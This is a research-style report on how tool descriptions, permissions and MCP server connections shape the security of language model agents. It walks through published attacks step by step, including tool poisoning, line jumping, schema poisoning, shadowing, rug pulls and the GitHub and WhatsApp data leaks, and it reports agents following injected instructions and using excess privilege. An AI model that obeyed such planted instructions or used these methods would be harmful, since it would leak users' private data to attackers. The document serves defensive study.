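# Security of Tool Descriptions, Permissions and Server Connections in Language Model Agents

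## What connects a language model to the tools it uses?

A language model agent is a language model running in a loop with ordinary software that carries out actions for it, such as searching the web, reading a file, sending an email or changing a record in a database. Each kind of available action is called a tool. Both the model and the layer between it and its tools affect what an agent can do and what an attacker can do with it. This layer consists of the descriptions that explain each tool's purpose to the model, the permissions that determine which actions are allowed, and the connections and credentials that link the agent to the programs behind the tools. The most widely used standard for this layer is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Security researchers were publishing attacks on MCP within half a year.

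### How text becomes action

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It cannot open a file or contact another computer, and it "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format, and a program that reads the model's output can then act on the request.

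The guide describes this as a loop. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The application runs the tool, then sends the whole conversation back to the model with the tool's output at the end. If the model replies with another call, the application repeats these two steps. The loop usually ends when the model writes an ordinary answer.

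The application has to resend the conversation because the model works only from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. An agent's context window holds the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the tools' output, but not the tools' code. Claude, Anthropic's model, receives a tool's description and input format before a call and the result afterwards, but no information about what the tool does while it runs. A model therefore has no direct way to check that a tool named `get_weather` only looks up the weather.

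### From function calling to MCP

OpenAI made this arrangement widely available in June 2023 under the name "function calling". As the software developer Willison (2023) described it, a developer sends function definitions to the model, the model returns JSON (a text format for structured data) that names the function to call, and the developer's code executes it. In the simplest case, one developer writes the application, the tools and their descriptions. ChatGPT plugins, from the same year, let outside companies supply tools, but only to ChatGPT. Other applications still needed a separate connector for every service.

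MCP replaces those connectors with one common set of messages, so a calendar company can write a single program that any compatible AI application can use. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). A month later MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), reported in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that the protocol had more than 2,500 contributors.

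Use of MCP has grown very quickly, although the published figures measure it only roughly. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the code libraries for building MCP programs. By November the figure was over 700 million, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026). These numbers far exceed the number of developers because automated systems download the same library repeatedly. Two other figures reflect actual use more closely. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August were 98 times their January level, partly because the January level was low. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than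 950 servers in Claude's public directory and millions of people using them every day.

Agent skills, which Anthropic published as another open standard in December 2025, are packages of instructions and files that an agent loads when a task requires them. As with function calling, plugins and MCP, someone writes text describing what the model can do and how, and software outside the model does it. Security depends heavily on the author of that text, who is usually the application's own developer with function calling but often an unknown third party with plugins, MCP and skills.

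### One request, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application that the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the component inside the host that holds the connection to one server. In the example in MCP's *Architecture overview*, Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when it connects to a server that reads local files. Sentry's server runs on Sentry's platform, while the file server runs on the user's own machine, so "server" here doesn't always mean a remote computer.

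Suppose a user has connected a calendar server and asks what is on for Friday. Before the model can help, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool it offers. A simple one might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "list_events",
  "title": "Calendar",
  "description": "List the events in the user's calendar on one day. Use this for questions about plans or free time.",
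  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The day to look up, as YYYY-MM-DD"
      }
    },
    "required": ["date"]
  }
}
```

The input schema is the machine-readable list of the tool's parameters, but it also contains free text, in this example the note on how to write the date. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines the title as an optional display name. The protocol does not prescribe a particular user interface, so hosts differ in what they show people of the rest of the tool's definition.

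| Part of the definition | Does the model read it? | Does the user normally see it? |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | Often, in a tool list or a permission prompt |
| `title` | Not necessarily; it is for display | Yes, where the host displays it |
| `description` | Yes | Only if the host shows it, sometimes after a click |
| `inputSchema`, with its notes on each parameter | Yes | Rarely; some hosts show the arguments of a call instead |

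Real descriptions tend to be longer than this one. Anthropic's *Define tools* warns developers that too brief a description doesn't give the model enough information about what a tool does and how to use it. So even a legitimate server may supply several paragraphs of instructions, most of which its users will never read.

The host combines the tool definitions from all its servers into one list and gives it to the model. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's models receive these definitions in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the context, where they take up space like any other text. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. Applications with many more can let the model search for tools and load their definitions only when it needs them.

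The model now has the question and the definition in its context, and it writes a call to `list_events` with the date 2026-12-11. The host finds the client for that tool and asks the user for approval if its settings require it. The host then has the client send the server a `tools/call` request with the same name and arguments. The server looks up the day and returns a line of text, such as "10:00 dentist, 14:00 budget meeting". The host adds this line to the context, and the model answers the user.

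The host handles these as separate messages from separate programs, but the model receives them in a much more uniform format. OpenAI (2025) published the exact text format that its open-weight gpt-oss models take as input. In that format, each tool definition becomes a few lines resembling program code, with the description as a comment above them. The user's question, the model's call and the tool's result follow in the same stream of text, with short markers showing where each message starts and who sent it.

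The tool list can also change after the user has connected a server. MCP lets a server add, remove or rewrite tools and send a notice to clients that have asked for one. A host typically then fetches the new list and gives it to the model.

### Prompt injection, and why models are open to it

Prompt injection is an attack in which a piece of text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in something the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, rather than in a message from the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction. A calendar entry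 from a stranger could also contain such an instruction. So could a tool's description, and the attack is then called tool poisoning.

Engineers were able to remove a similar weakness from older technologies. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person could whistle commands into the phone. This ended when a new signalling standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*). Databases have a similar remedy, the parameterised query, which passes a user's input to the database as data, whatever it contains.

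David C argues that nobody can apply the same remedy to current language models, because a model doesn't handle instructions and data separately and predicts the next token from all the text so far. The cause is the models' design. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a model's context to one another, works the same way on every token, whether it comes from the user, a retrieved document or an attacker.

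Developers do label the text by role. The gpt-oss format has five roles, and OpenAI trained the models to rank them when instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and finally tool. But the model learns to respect these labels only through training, and other features of the text can outweigh them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The researchers trained the probes on identical passages inside different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested them on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all markers removed, and 85% when the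 entire conversation was marked as coming from the user. The style of the passage, which an attacker can choose, determined the result.

Measurements of a model's internal representations offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares how a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, represents 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts. The paper's measure of statistical distance between the two groups rose from about 0.61 at the input to about 0.91 in the eighth layer, then fell steadily towards the output. The paper interprets this as the model partly separating instructions from user text, then losing the separation before it matters. However, the comparison covers only one model, and the average distance between two sets of texts does not show what the model would do with a particular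 command. The result is still consistent with *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), which calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful but adds that "they do not create a hard security boundary".

In the gpt-oss format, a tool's output has the lowest rank, but the definitions of function tools belong in the developer message, which ranks above the user's messages. If a host puts definitions from an outside server there, that server's text is labeled as having more authority than the user's request.

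### Who controls each part of the layer

The server's author writes the tool descriptions and can revise them later. A host can refuse a tool or leave it out of the model's list, but it relies on the server's account of what the tool does. It also relies on the server for tool annotations, which are optional labels such as "read-only". The MCP specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

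Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Someone other than the user may authorise a server. Anthropic, for example, lets a company's administrator do so once for the whole organisation, and employees then have the connection from their first login.

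Control over connections is more divided. The host opens and closes them, the server's operator runs the other end, and the service that holds the data issues the access token, the credential that lets a program act on an account. MCP is meant to keep servers apart, so a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The calendar server in the example receives a request for the events on 11 December, but not the reason for it. This separation limits what servers can read, but not what they can write into the model's context. A weather server cannot see the traffic between the host and a company's payroll server, but its description is in the same context that the model uses to write its payroll calls.

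## How do tools, permissions and connections set the limits of what an agent can do?

An agent can carry out an action only if a connected server offers a tool for it, the host's policy allows the call, the credential the tool uses authorises it, and the environment in which the tool runs permits it. The actions that meet all four conditions are the agent's reachable actions, and an attacker who misleads the model can obtain only these. For example, a weather server's description can influence the payroll calls that a model writes, but it doesn't affect whether those calls succeed.

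### Reachable actions

An action here means an operation on a particular resource, such as reading the files of one code repository. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) likewise defines an agent's "effective authority" as the operation–resource pairs it can cause a system to perform at a given moment.

Tool names are too coarse a basis for permission rules. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The task requires the agent to raise standing order 7 to 1,200, but the notice also contains a hidden instruction to redirect standing order 6 to the attacker's account. Both changes are calls to the same tool with different arguments, so a rule based on tool names has to allow both or block both.

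For a single server *s*, the reachable actions are the intersection of four sets:

```
R(s) = T(s) ∩ P(s) ∩ C(s) ∩ E(s)
```

T(s) contains the actions that the server's tools can perform, P(s) those that the host's policy lets through, C(s) those that the credential authorises, and E(s) those that the execution environment allows. The host's own built-in tools count as one more server. The reachable actions of the whole agent are the union over all its servers:

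```
R = R(s1) ∪ R(s2) ∪ ... ∪ R(sn)
```

Tool descriptions do not appear in either formula because T(s) depends on what a tool's code does. A new description can change which reachable action the model chooses and with what arguments, but it does not change R. A new connection adds the new server's actions to the union. A wider credential enlarges C(s), but it adds to R(s) only the newly authorised actions that also meet the other three conditions. Removing an action from any of the four sets removes it from R(s), but the agent can still perform it if it is reachable through another server.

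R can also change while the agent works, since some actions alter the limits. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, describe an injected instruction that makes an agent add a line to a terminal's startup file, after which the attacker's script runs in every new terminal session. Misleading text can therefore enlarge R indirectly if R already contains an action that enlarges it. R covers only what happens through the agent's calls, but a malicious server can use any credential it holds without waiting for a call.

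### A worked example

Suppose a user connects an agent to three servers, one each for email, code repositories and web search. The user has one mailbox and two repositories, a public one called `site` and a private one called `payroll`. On a code-hosting service, an issue is a bug report or comment that other users can post, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code.

| Server | Actions its tools offer | What blocks some of them | Reachable actions |
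|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read, send and delete mail (3) | The host's policy blocks deletion | Read mail, send mail (2) |
| Code repositories | Read issues, read code, open a pull request and delete the repository, for both `site` and `payroll` (8) | The access token does not authorise deletion | Read issues, read code and open a pull request, for both repositories (6) |
| Web search | Search the web, open public pages, open pages on the company's internal network (3) | A firewall blocks the internal network | Search the web, open public pages (2) |

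The servers offer 14 actions, and the agent can reach 10. If the user replaces the access token with one that covers only `site`, the agent loses the three actions on `payroll` and can reach 7, even though the tools, their descriptions and the model are unchanged. If the user instead keeps the old token and blocks sending mail, the agent can reach 9.

The number of actions is a poor measure of risk, however, because whether private data can get out depends on which actions the agent can combine. With the 7 remaining actions, the agent can still read private mail and send it to a stranger. With the 9 actions, it cannot send mail, but it can copy code from `payroll` into a public pull request on `site`.

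### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that meets all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the private data and send it out.

The agent in the worked example has three tools, each of which a cautious user could reasonably accept alone. Web search exposes the agent to text written by strangers, but gives it no private data for them to steal. A tool that reads `payroll` gives the agent access to secrets, but no way to receive an attacker's text or send anything out. A tool that sends mail can reach anyone, but gives the agent nothing confidential to send. Together, the three tools are enough for a hidden instruction on a web page to make the agent email the payroll code to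 the page's author.

Some tools fill two of the roles. A mailbox holds private messages and accepts mail from anyone. A tool that opens web pages brings in untrusted text and can also carry data out, because the agent can put stolen text in the address it requests. Willison points out that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, so the vendor of any one tool cannot prevent the combination. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol project's blog, therefore treat risk as a property of the session and write that a tool such as `search_emails` "isn't safe or dangerous on its own".

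Disconnecting `payroll` halfway through a session does not help if the agent has already read the code, because the text remains in its context window. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that a system record every sensitive property a session has acquired, and refuse a request that would complete the trifecta even after the agent has given up the earlier access. They present only a design and an illustrative simulation, so it is still unknown how much ordinary work the system would obstruct. They acknowledge that an agent could no longer move private code to a public repository at its owner's request without a special exception.

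A simpler approach is to separate tools from the start. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends grouping them by the sensitivity of the data they handle, with public tools for public data and separate, controlled access to anything confidential.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave the underlying failure its name. It recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The company gave the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only whether the compiler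 had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had its own permission to write the statistics and its user's permission to write the debugging output, but no way to specify which one a given write should use. Checking file names would not have solved this, since some users could have a legitimate reason to write to that directory and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

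Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

The compiler's own permission is an example of ambient authority, which a program can use for any request without specifying which right it relies on. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* give a modern version of Hardy's remedy, in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and gives the compiler access only to that file. This also satisfies Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege, that a component should have exactly the rights its job requires. Organisations rarely achieve this. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs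 attached to code repositories, in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed.

An agent that holds its user's credentials closely resembles the compiler. When it reads a repository, the repository's name is ordinary text that the model wrote, and the access token covers that repository whatever led the model to name it. If the name came from a stranger's message, the service still receives a valid request from the user's account. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority. They argue that a system should check at every call whose authority the agent is exercising and for what task. (A separate flaw in OAuth, the standard by which many servers obtain their tokens, goes by the same name.)

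The software around the model often carries out tool calls without independently verifying them. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found this in the four desktop hosts they examined, Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. Such applications run with the privileges of the user who installed them.

Capabilities would help an agent less than they helped the compiler. In the compiler, separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could give each piece its own capability. A model writes all its calls from a single context, so an agent with capabilities for both `site` and `payroll` could still follow an instruction to copy from one to the other. The remaining remedy is to give the agent fewer rights for each task.

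### The GitHub demonstration

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs publicly demonstrated the pattern in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025. They used GitHub's official MCP server with Claude Desktop and the model Claude 4 Opus. Their demo account had one public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones.

Anyone can post an issue on a public GitHub repository, so the researchers planted one on the Pacman project. Nothing in it resembled a technical exploit. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the issue praised the project, complained that its author was not widely recognised, and asked the reader to look through the README files (the introductory pages) of all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author.

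The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions to read the private repositories, and opened a public pull request on the Pacman project containing the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

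The attack required no bug in the server and no malicious tool. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server works through the user's account. This one server provided all three parts of the trifecta, since it could read strangers' issues, read private repositories and publish pull requests. The NSA correctly blames blanket access to public and private repositories, but its account also refers to "malicious or compromised tools", which the demonstration did not use.

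Parkinson and colleagues work out how much access such a task needs. A classic GitHub token with the broad `repo` scope gives an agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and access to every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository requires only two read-only tools on that repository. A token restricted to reading that repository would have stopped the attack.

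A read-only token limited to the Pacman repository blocks both access to other repositories and writing, and either restriction alone would have prevented this leak. With full write access to only the Pacman repository, the agent could have opened a pull request but would have found nothing private to put in it. If the token had instead allowed the agent to read every repository but not write, the agent could have collected the private details but not published them on GitHub. Limiting the repositories is safer because a read-only token still lets private data into the context window, where a tool from another server could send it on.

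The user's next task, however, may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. Invariant Labs instead proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. In the demonstration, the agent opened the public repository first, so the rule would have blocked every private one. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning MCP tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access credentials (GitHub, 2025). This could catch a leaked password but not a salary or a plan to emigrate, because neither resembles a credential.

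### Chains across servers

In the GitHub case, one server supplied every part of the attack. Zhao and colleagues, in a paper first titled *Mind Your Server*, investigated how easily an attacker could assemble the parts from several benign servers. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and an open-source list. They used a language model to check each tool's description and schema for three abilities: bringing in outside text, reading private data, and sending data out. Three reviewers checked the model's labels. This left 5,666 potentially risky tools, which the researchers ran in a real host to see whether they worked as described.

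The tests confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%) had at least one of three abilities. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Very few had more than one ability, and only two had all three. Most of the danger therefore lies in combinations of tools, which a review of individual tools would miss. The confirmed count may be too low, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the team could not register for.

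The team then built ten chains from popular tools, with one tool for each role. They assembled nine by pairing tools from different servers at random, and took the tenth entirely from a Microsoft 365 server. For each chain, they published a page or message containing an injected instruction, had the user make a routine request to read it, and checked whether private data reached the attacker's address. They tried each chain ten times in the code editor Cursor, with its default model and automatic approval of tool calls.

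Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, though only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded overall. The most successful chain fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, and it worked 8 times out of 10. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a project-planning board and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers concluded that a model is harder to lead through a series of largely unrelated tools.

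### Where reachability is a poor guide

The actions available to an agent limit the damage it can do, and a model that refuses injected instructions can keep the damage far below that limit. Zhao and colleagues repeated the web page, file and email chain with several models in five host applications, using three versions of the injected text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted in all 75 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 trials, and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. All of these agents had the same three tools, so anyone reviewing only their permissions would have rated them equally dangerous.

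The two perfect scores apply to three fixed texts, though, and a real attacker can keep rewriting the injection. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, a fairly simple injection worked on Claude 4 Opus, which Invariant Labs describes as very recent and highly aligned. Sharma and colleagues point out that if a model ignores an injected instruction, a security test records a failed attack, even if the defence would have allowed the harmful call. The call is still permitted, so another injection, or another model that the developer installs, could trigger it.

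Agents also use more privilege than they need even when nobody is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Parkinson and colleagues report that across 544 scenarios, 6 of the 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have been enough. Limiting agents to the privileges they need therefore limits ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

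The account is also weak for very broad tools, especially a shell, which runs any command the user could type. Zhao and colleagues show that one command-execution tool could fill every role in their chains, since it can download a page, read a file and upload the contents. Hungerford and colleagues describe an agent with unrestrained shell access as "one injected instruction away from exfiltration", whether the shell comes through MCP or is built into the host.

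A shell lets an agent get around most of the limits in the worked example. Suppose the user has restricted the repository token to `site` and blocked the sending of mail, then adds a shell server to the same agent. If the user's laptop has a copy of `payroll`, the agent can read it as a local file and send the contents out with a web request, even though the mail tool is blocked. If the old token is still in a configuration file, the agent can use it to regain access to `payroll`. To restore the limits, the user has to restrict the shell itself, for example by running it in a sandbox without those files or an open network connection.

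## How can a tool description take over an agent?

Whoever writes a tool description can give the agent instructions before the user has typed anything, though the description can't give the agent new actions to take. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer named this attack tool poisoning in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025).

### Instructions in the description

Their example was a tool that adds two numbers. In outline, its definition looked like this, with the attacker's text replaced by a summary in brackets:

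```
name:         add
description:  Adds two numbers.
              [Instruction to read a private file first and to
               pass its contents in "sidenote"]
parameters:   a (number), b (number), sidenote (text)
```

Invariant Labs connected the tool to the code editor Cursor and asked for a simple addition. Li and Gao explain that the attack then takes two tool calls. The model first calls the host's own file-reading tool, and the host adds the file's contents to the context. The model then calls `add` with the two numbers and puts the file's contents in `sidenote`. The attacker's server receives the file and returns the correct sum.

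In the experiment, the agent gave away Cursor's MCP configuration file, which typically stores credentials for other servers, and an SSH private key, which lets its holder log in to other computers. The tool description also contained an instruction to talk about the mathematics of addition and not mention the file. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the key was not visible even in the expanded dialog.

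A malicious tool of this kind supplies two parts of the lethal trifecta by itself. Its description is untrusted content, and its parameters can carry data out, because every argument goes to the attacker's server. The third part is access to private data, which a coding agent that can read local files already has.

A malicious tool description does not need sophisticated wording. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, report that their most successful descriptions combined the name of a legitimate tool, a specific destination for the data and a reason, such as compliance record-keeping. They suggest the model treats the instruction as a necessary step in the user's task, although they did not check this against the model's internal state.

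A description can also stay inactive until a trigger appears. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The trigger could also be text that looks like an access key or the name of an internal project.

### Line jumping

In the addition example, the user asked for something that the poisoned tool does. Trail of Bits, a security company, pointed out later in April 2025 that the attack also works if nobody uses the tool. The company called this "line jumping" because the description reaches the model before any checks on tool calls take place.

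Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* gives the example of a tool that supposedly describes the user's workstation. Its description falsely states that the user's operating system requires a certain prefix on every command. The prefix is itself a command that opens the user's home directory to every account on the computer. If the user later asks how much disk space is left, the model puts the prefix before the correct command and passes both to an ordinary shell tool. The applications and models that Trail of Bits tried, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction.

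The attack gets around two protections in MCP. Users are supposed to consent before a tool runs, but the poisoned tool does not run. MCP also keeps servers apart, but the model reads text from one server and writes calls to another, so the servers don't need to communicate directly.

A server's tool descriptions can influence the model "before any tool is even invoked," as Trail of Bits says of these attacks, but they usually cause harm only through a tool call. The prefixed command, for example, still passes through the host as a call to the shell tool, where the user or a policy can stop it. But the user has to notice a bad argument in a call to a trusted tool. Trail of Bits doubts that many will, since people tend to consult an assistant about tasks they don't fully understand. A description could also do harm without any tool call, by leading the model to write insecure code or leave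 a security warning out of its answer.

### The attacker's goal in symbols

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, a set of tests for agents that use MCP, express the goal of such an attack as a quantity that the attacker tries to make as large as possible. For an instruction in a tool description, it is:

```
E[q ~ π]  1( Agent( LLM(p ⊕ T ⊕ Tm, q, O), T + Tm ) = am )
```

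| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `q ~ π` | A user's request *q*, drawn at random from the requests that users make, π |
| `p` | The system prompt (the system message) |
| `T` | The honest tools |
| `Tm` | The attacker's tools |
| `⊕` | Joining pieces of text together |
| `O` | What the agent has observed so far, including earlier tool results |
| `LLM(...)` | The model's plan, given all this text |
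| `Agent(..., T + Tm)` | What the agent does with that plan when both sets of tools are available |
| `am` | The malicious action that the attacker wants |
| `1(...)` | 1 if the agent takes that action, 0 if it does not |
| `E` | The average over all requests |

The result is the expected share of requests on which the agent does what the attacker wants. The attacker controls only `Tm` and does not know *q* in advance, so the same text has to work for many requests. In the benchmark, the attacker's description is a legitimate tool's description followed by an instruction, for example to shut down a particular program on the user's computer.

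`Tm` appears twice because the attacker's tools are both text that the model reads and programs that the agent can call. The addition tool attack needs both, since the stolen file leaves through a call to the tool, while line jumping needs only the text.

### Instructions in the schema

In *Poison everywhere*, Simcha Kosman (2025) of the security company CyberArk tested the other fields of a tool's definition in Cursor by changing the code that generates a server's input schema. Kosman calls the attack full-schema poisoning.

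The results depended on how strictly Cursor checked each field. It rejected a tool with an instruction in a parameter's type field because the schema was no longer valid. An instruction in the list of required parameters influenced the model, but Cursor refused the resulting call because it contained an unknown parameter. An instruction in an invented field worked because Cursor accepted the field and passed it to the model.

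Kosman's last test used a tool with a clean description and no instruction anywhere. The name of one parameter indicated that it should hold the contents of the user's SSH key, and the model read the file and filled in the parameter. Models normally have to infer what to put in a parameter from its name, so the attack exploits an ability they need to use tools.

The model receives the schema with the description, but the schema has the most influence when the model fills in the arguments of a call. Unlike line jumping, an attack through a parameter therefore generally requires the agent to call the attacker's tool. The request can also look ordinary. For example, one parameter in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is the name of the language model in use, which a tool rarely needs but a user might not mind sharing.

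### Winning the choice between tools

An attacker can also offer a tool that does the same job as a legitimate one and try to get the model to choose it instead. Zhang and colleagues include two simple ways to do this. In a name collision, the malicious tool uses the legitimate tool's name with a small addition, such as a version number. In preference manipulation, it uses the legitimate tool's description but adds a line of praise at the start, such as a claim that it is the best tool in the world.

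The model compares tool descriptions when it decides which tool to call. If it picks the attacker's tool, the agent still does the task the user requested, but it sends the arguments to a different server. These arguments could include a customer's details or the text of a contract. The attacker's tool can then return a correct result, and the agent has no way to see what else the tool did.

Sometimes the model chooses the right tool but the host calls the wrong one. Li and Gao gave two servers a tool with the same name and found that Cursor always called whichever came first in its tool list. Cursor had added each server's name as a prefix to tell the tools apart, but it ignored the prefixes when it made the call. An attacker then needs only an identical tool name and an earlier place in the user's configuration file, without any persuasive wording.

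### Shadowing and implicit poisoning

In tool shadowing, a malicious tool's description changes how the agent uses a trusted tool. In Invariant Labs' experiment, Cursor was connected to a trusted server for sending email and a malicious server with an addition tool. In the addition tool's description, the attacker claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address, and that the email system would find the real recipient in the body of the message. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else, without ever calling the addition tool.

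Li and Gao reproduced the attack in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, though one combination of host and model resisted it. All the hosts except Cline summarise tool calls by default, so a user would see only that the email had been sent. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call and displayed a message that the request seemed to violate its usage policy. In other runs, it displayed the message but made the call anyway.

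In shadowing, the agent uses the right tool for the user's request but with the wrong arguments. Implicit poisoning makes the agent use a different honest tool. In an example from *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the agent to read a file, but a poisoned description elsewhere in the agent's context makes it call the honest `write_file` tool instead and change the user's SSH key. The attacker has to know which tools the honest server offers, but this is easy to find out for a public server.

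Papers do not distinguish the two terms consistently, but in both cases the agent never calls the attacker's tool. A monitor that looks for suspicious calls to unfamiliar servers will therefore find none. Restricting the malicious server's credentials or sandboxing it does not help either, because that server only supplies a paragraph of text, and the call goes to a trusted server with the user's own credentials. Limiting the legitimate tool still helps, for example with a list of permitted email recipients.

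### The rug pull

A server's author can change a tool description after the user has read and approved it, an attack called a rug pull. The model reads the new text when the host next fetches the tool list. Li and Gao found that hosts fetch the list after a restart, when the user turns a server off and on, or when the configuration changes. The four hosts they examined accepted the new text without validating it.

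How quickly an author can change a tool's description depends on where the server runs. A hosted server sends the description each time a client requests it, so its operator can change the text at any time, or send a malicious version only to certain users, without altering anything on the user's computer. A local server is a package of files on the user's disk, so its description normally stays the same until the user installs a new version.

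A local package can update itself without the user noticing. Users often start local servers with `npx`, a command that downloads and runs packages from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Li and Gao note that if the configuration specifies the "latest" version, `npx` fetches the newest release every time it runs. A local server can also change its description without an update, because the program can generate the text when it starts. The code might return a harmless description one day and a malicious one the next, so someone who checked the first description but not the code would find nothing wrong.

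### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, published on 7 April 2025, demonstrates an attack that combines shadowing with a rug pull. The user's agent, Cursor, is connected to a trusted server that reads and sends WhatsApp messages. The user also installs a second server that an attacker controls, which offers a random fact of the day.

When the user installs the fact server, its only tool has a one-line description that matches its name, and the user approves it. The server is programmed to return a different description from its second start onward, and Cursor does not tell the user about the change.

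The new description concerns the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages. It instructs the agent to send all messages to the attacker's phone number, which it presents as a relay that forwards them to the right person. It also claims that the relay needs a copy of the user's recent chats to verify the sender, and that the system will crash otherwise.

Later, the user asks the agent to send someone a short greeting. If the agent has already listed the user's chats in that session, the chat contents are in its context. The model writes a call to the legitimate sending tool with the attacker's number as the recipient. The message contains the greeting, a long row of spaces and then the chat history.

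Cursor asks the user to approve this call. The dialog displays a phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong, and a message that appears to be only "Hi". The stolen chats are further to the right, and Cursor hides the scroll bar that would reveal them. When the user approves, WhatsApp delivers the history to the attacker.

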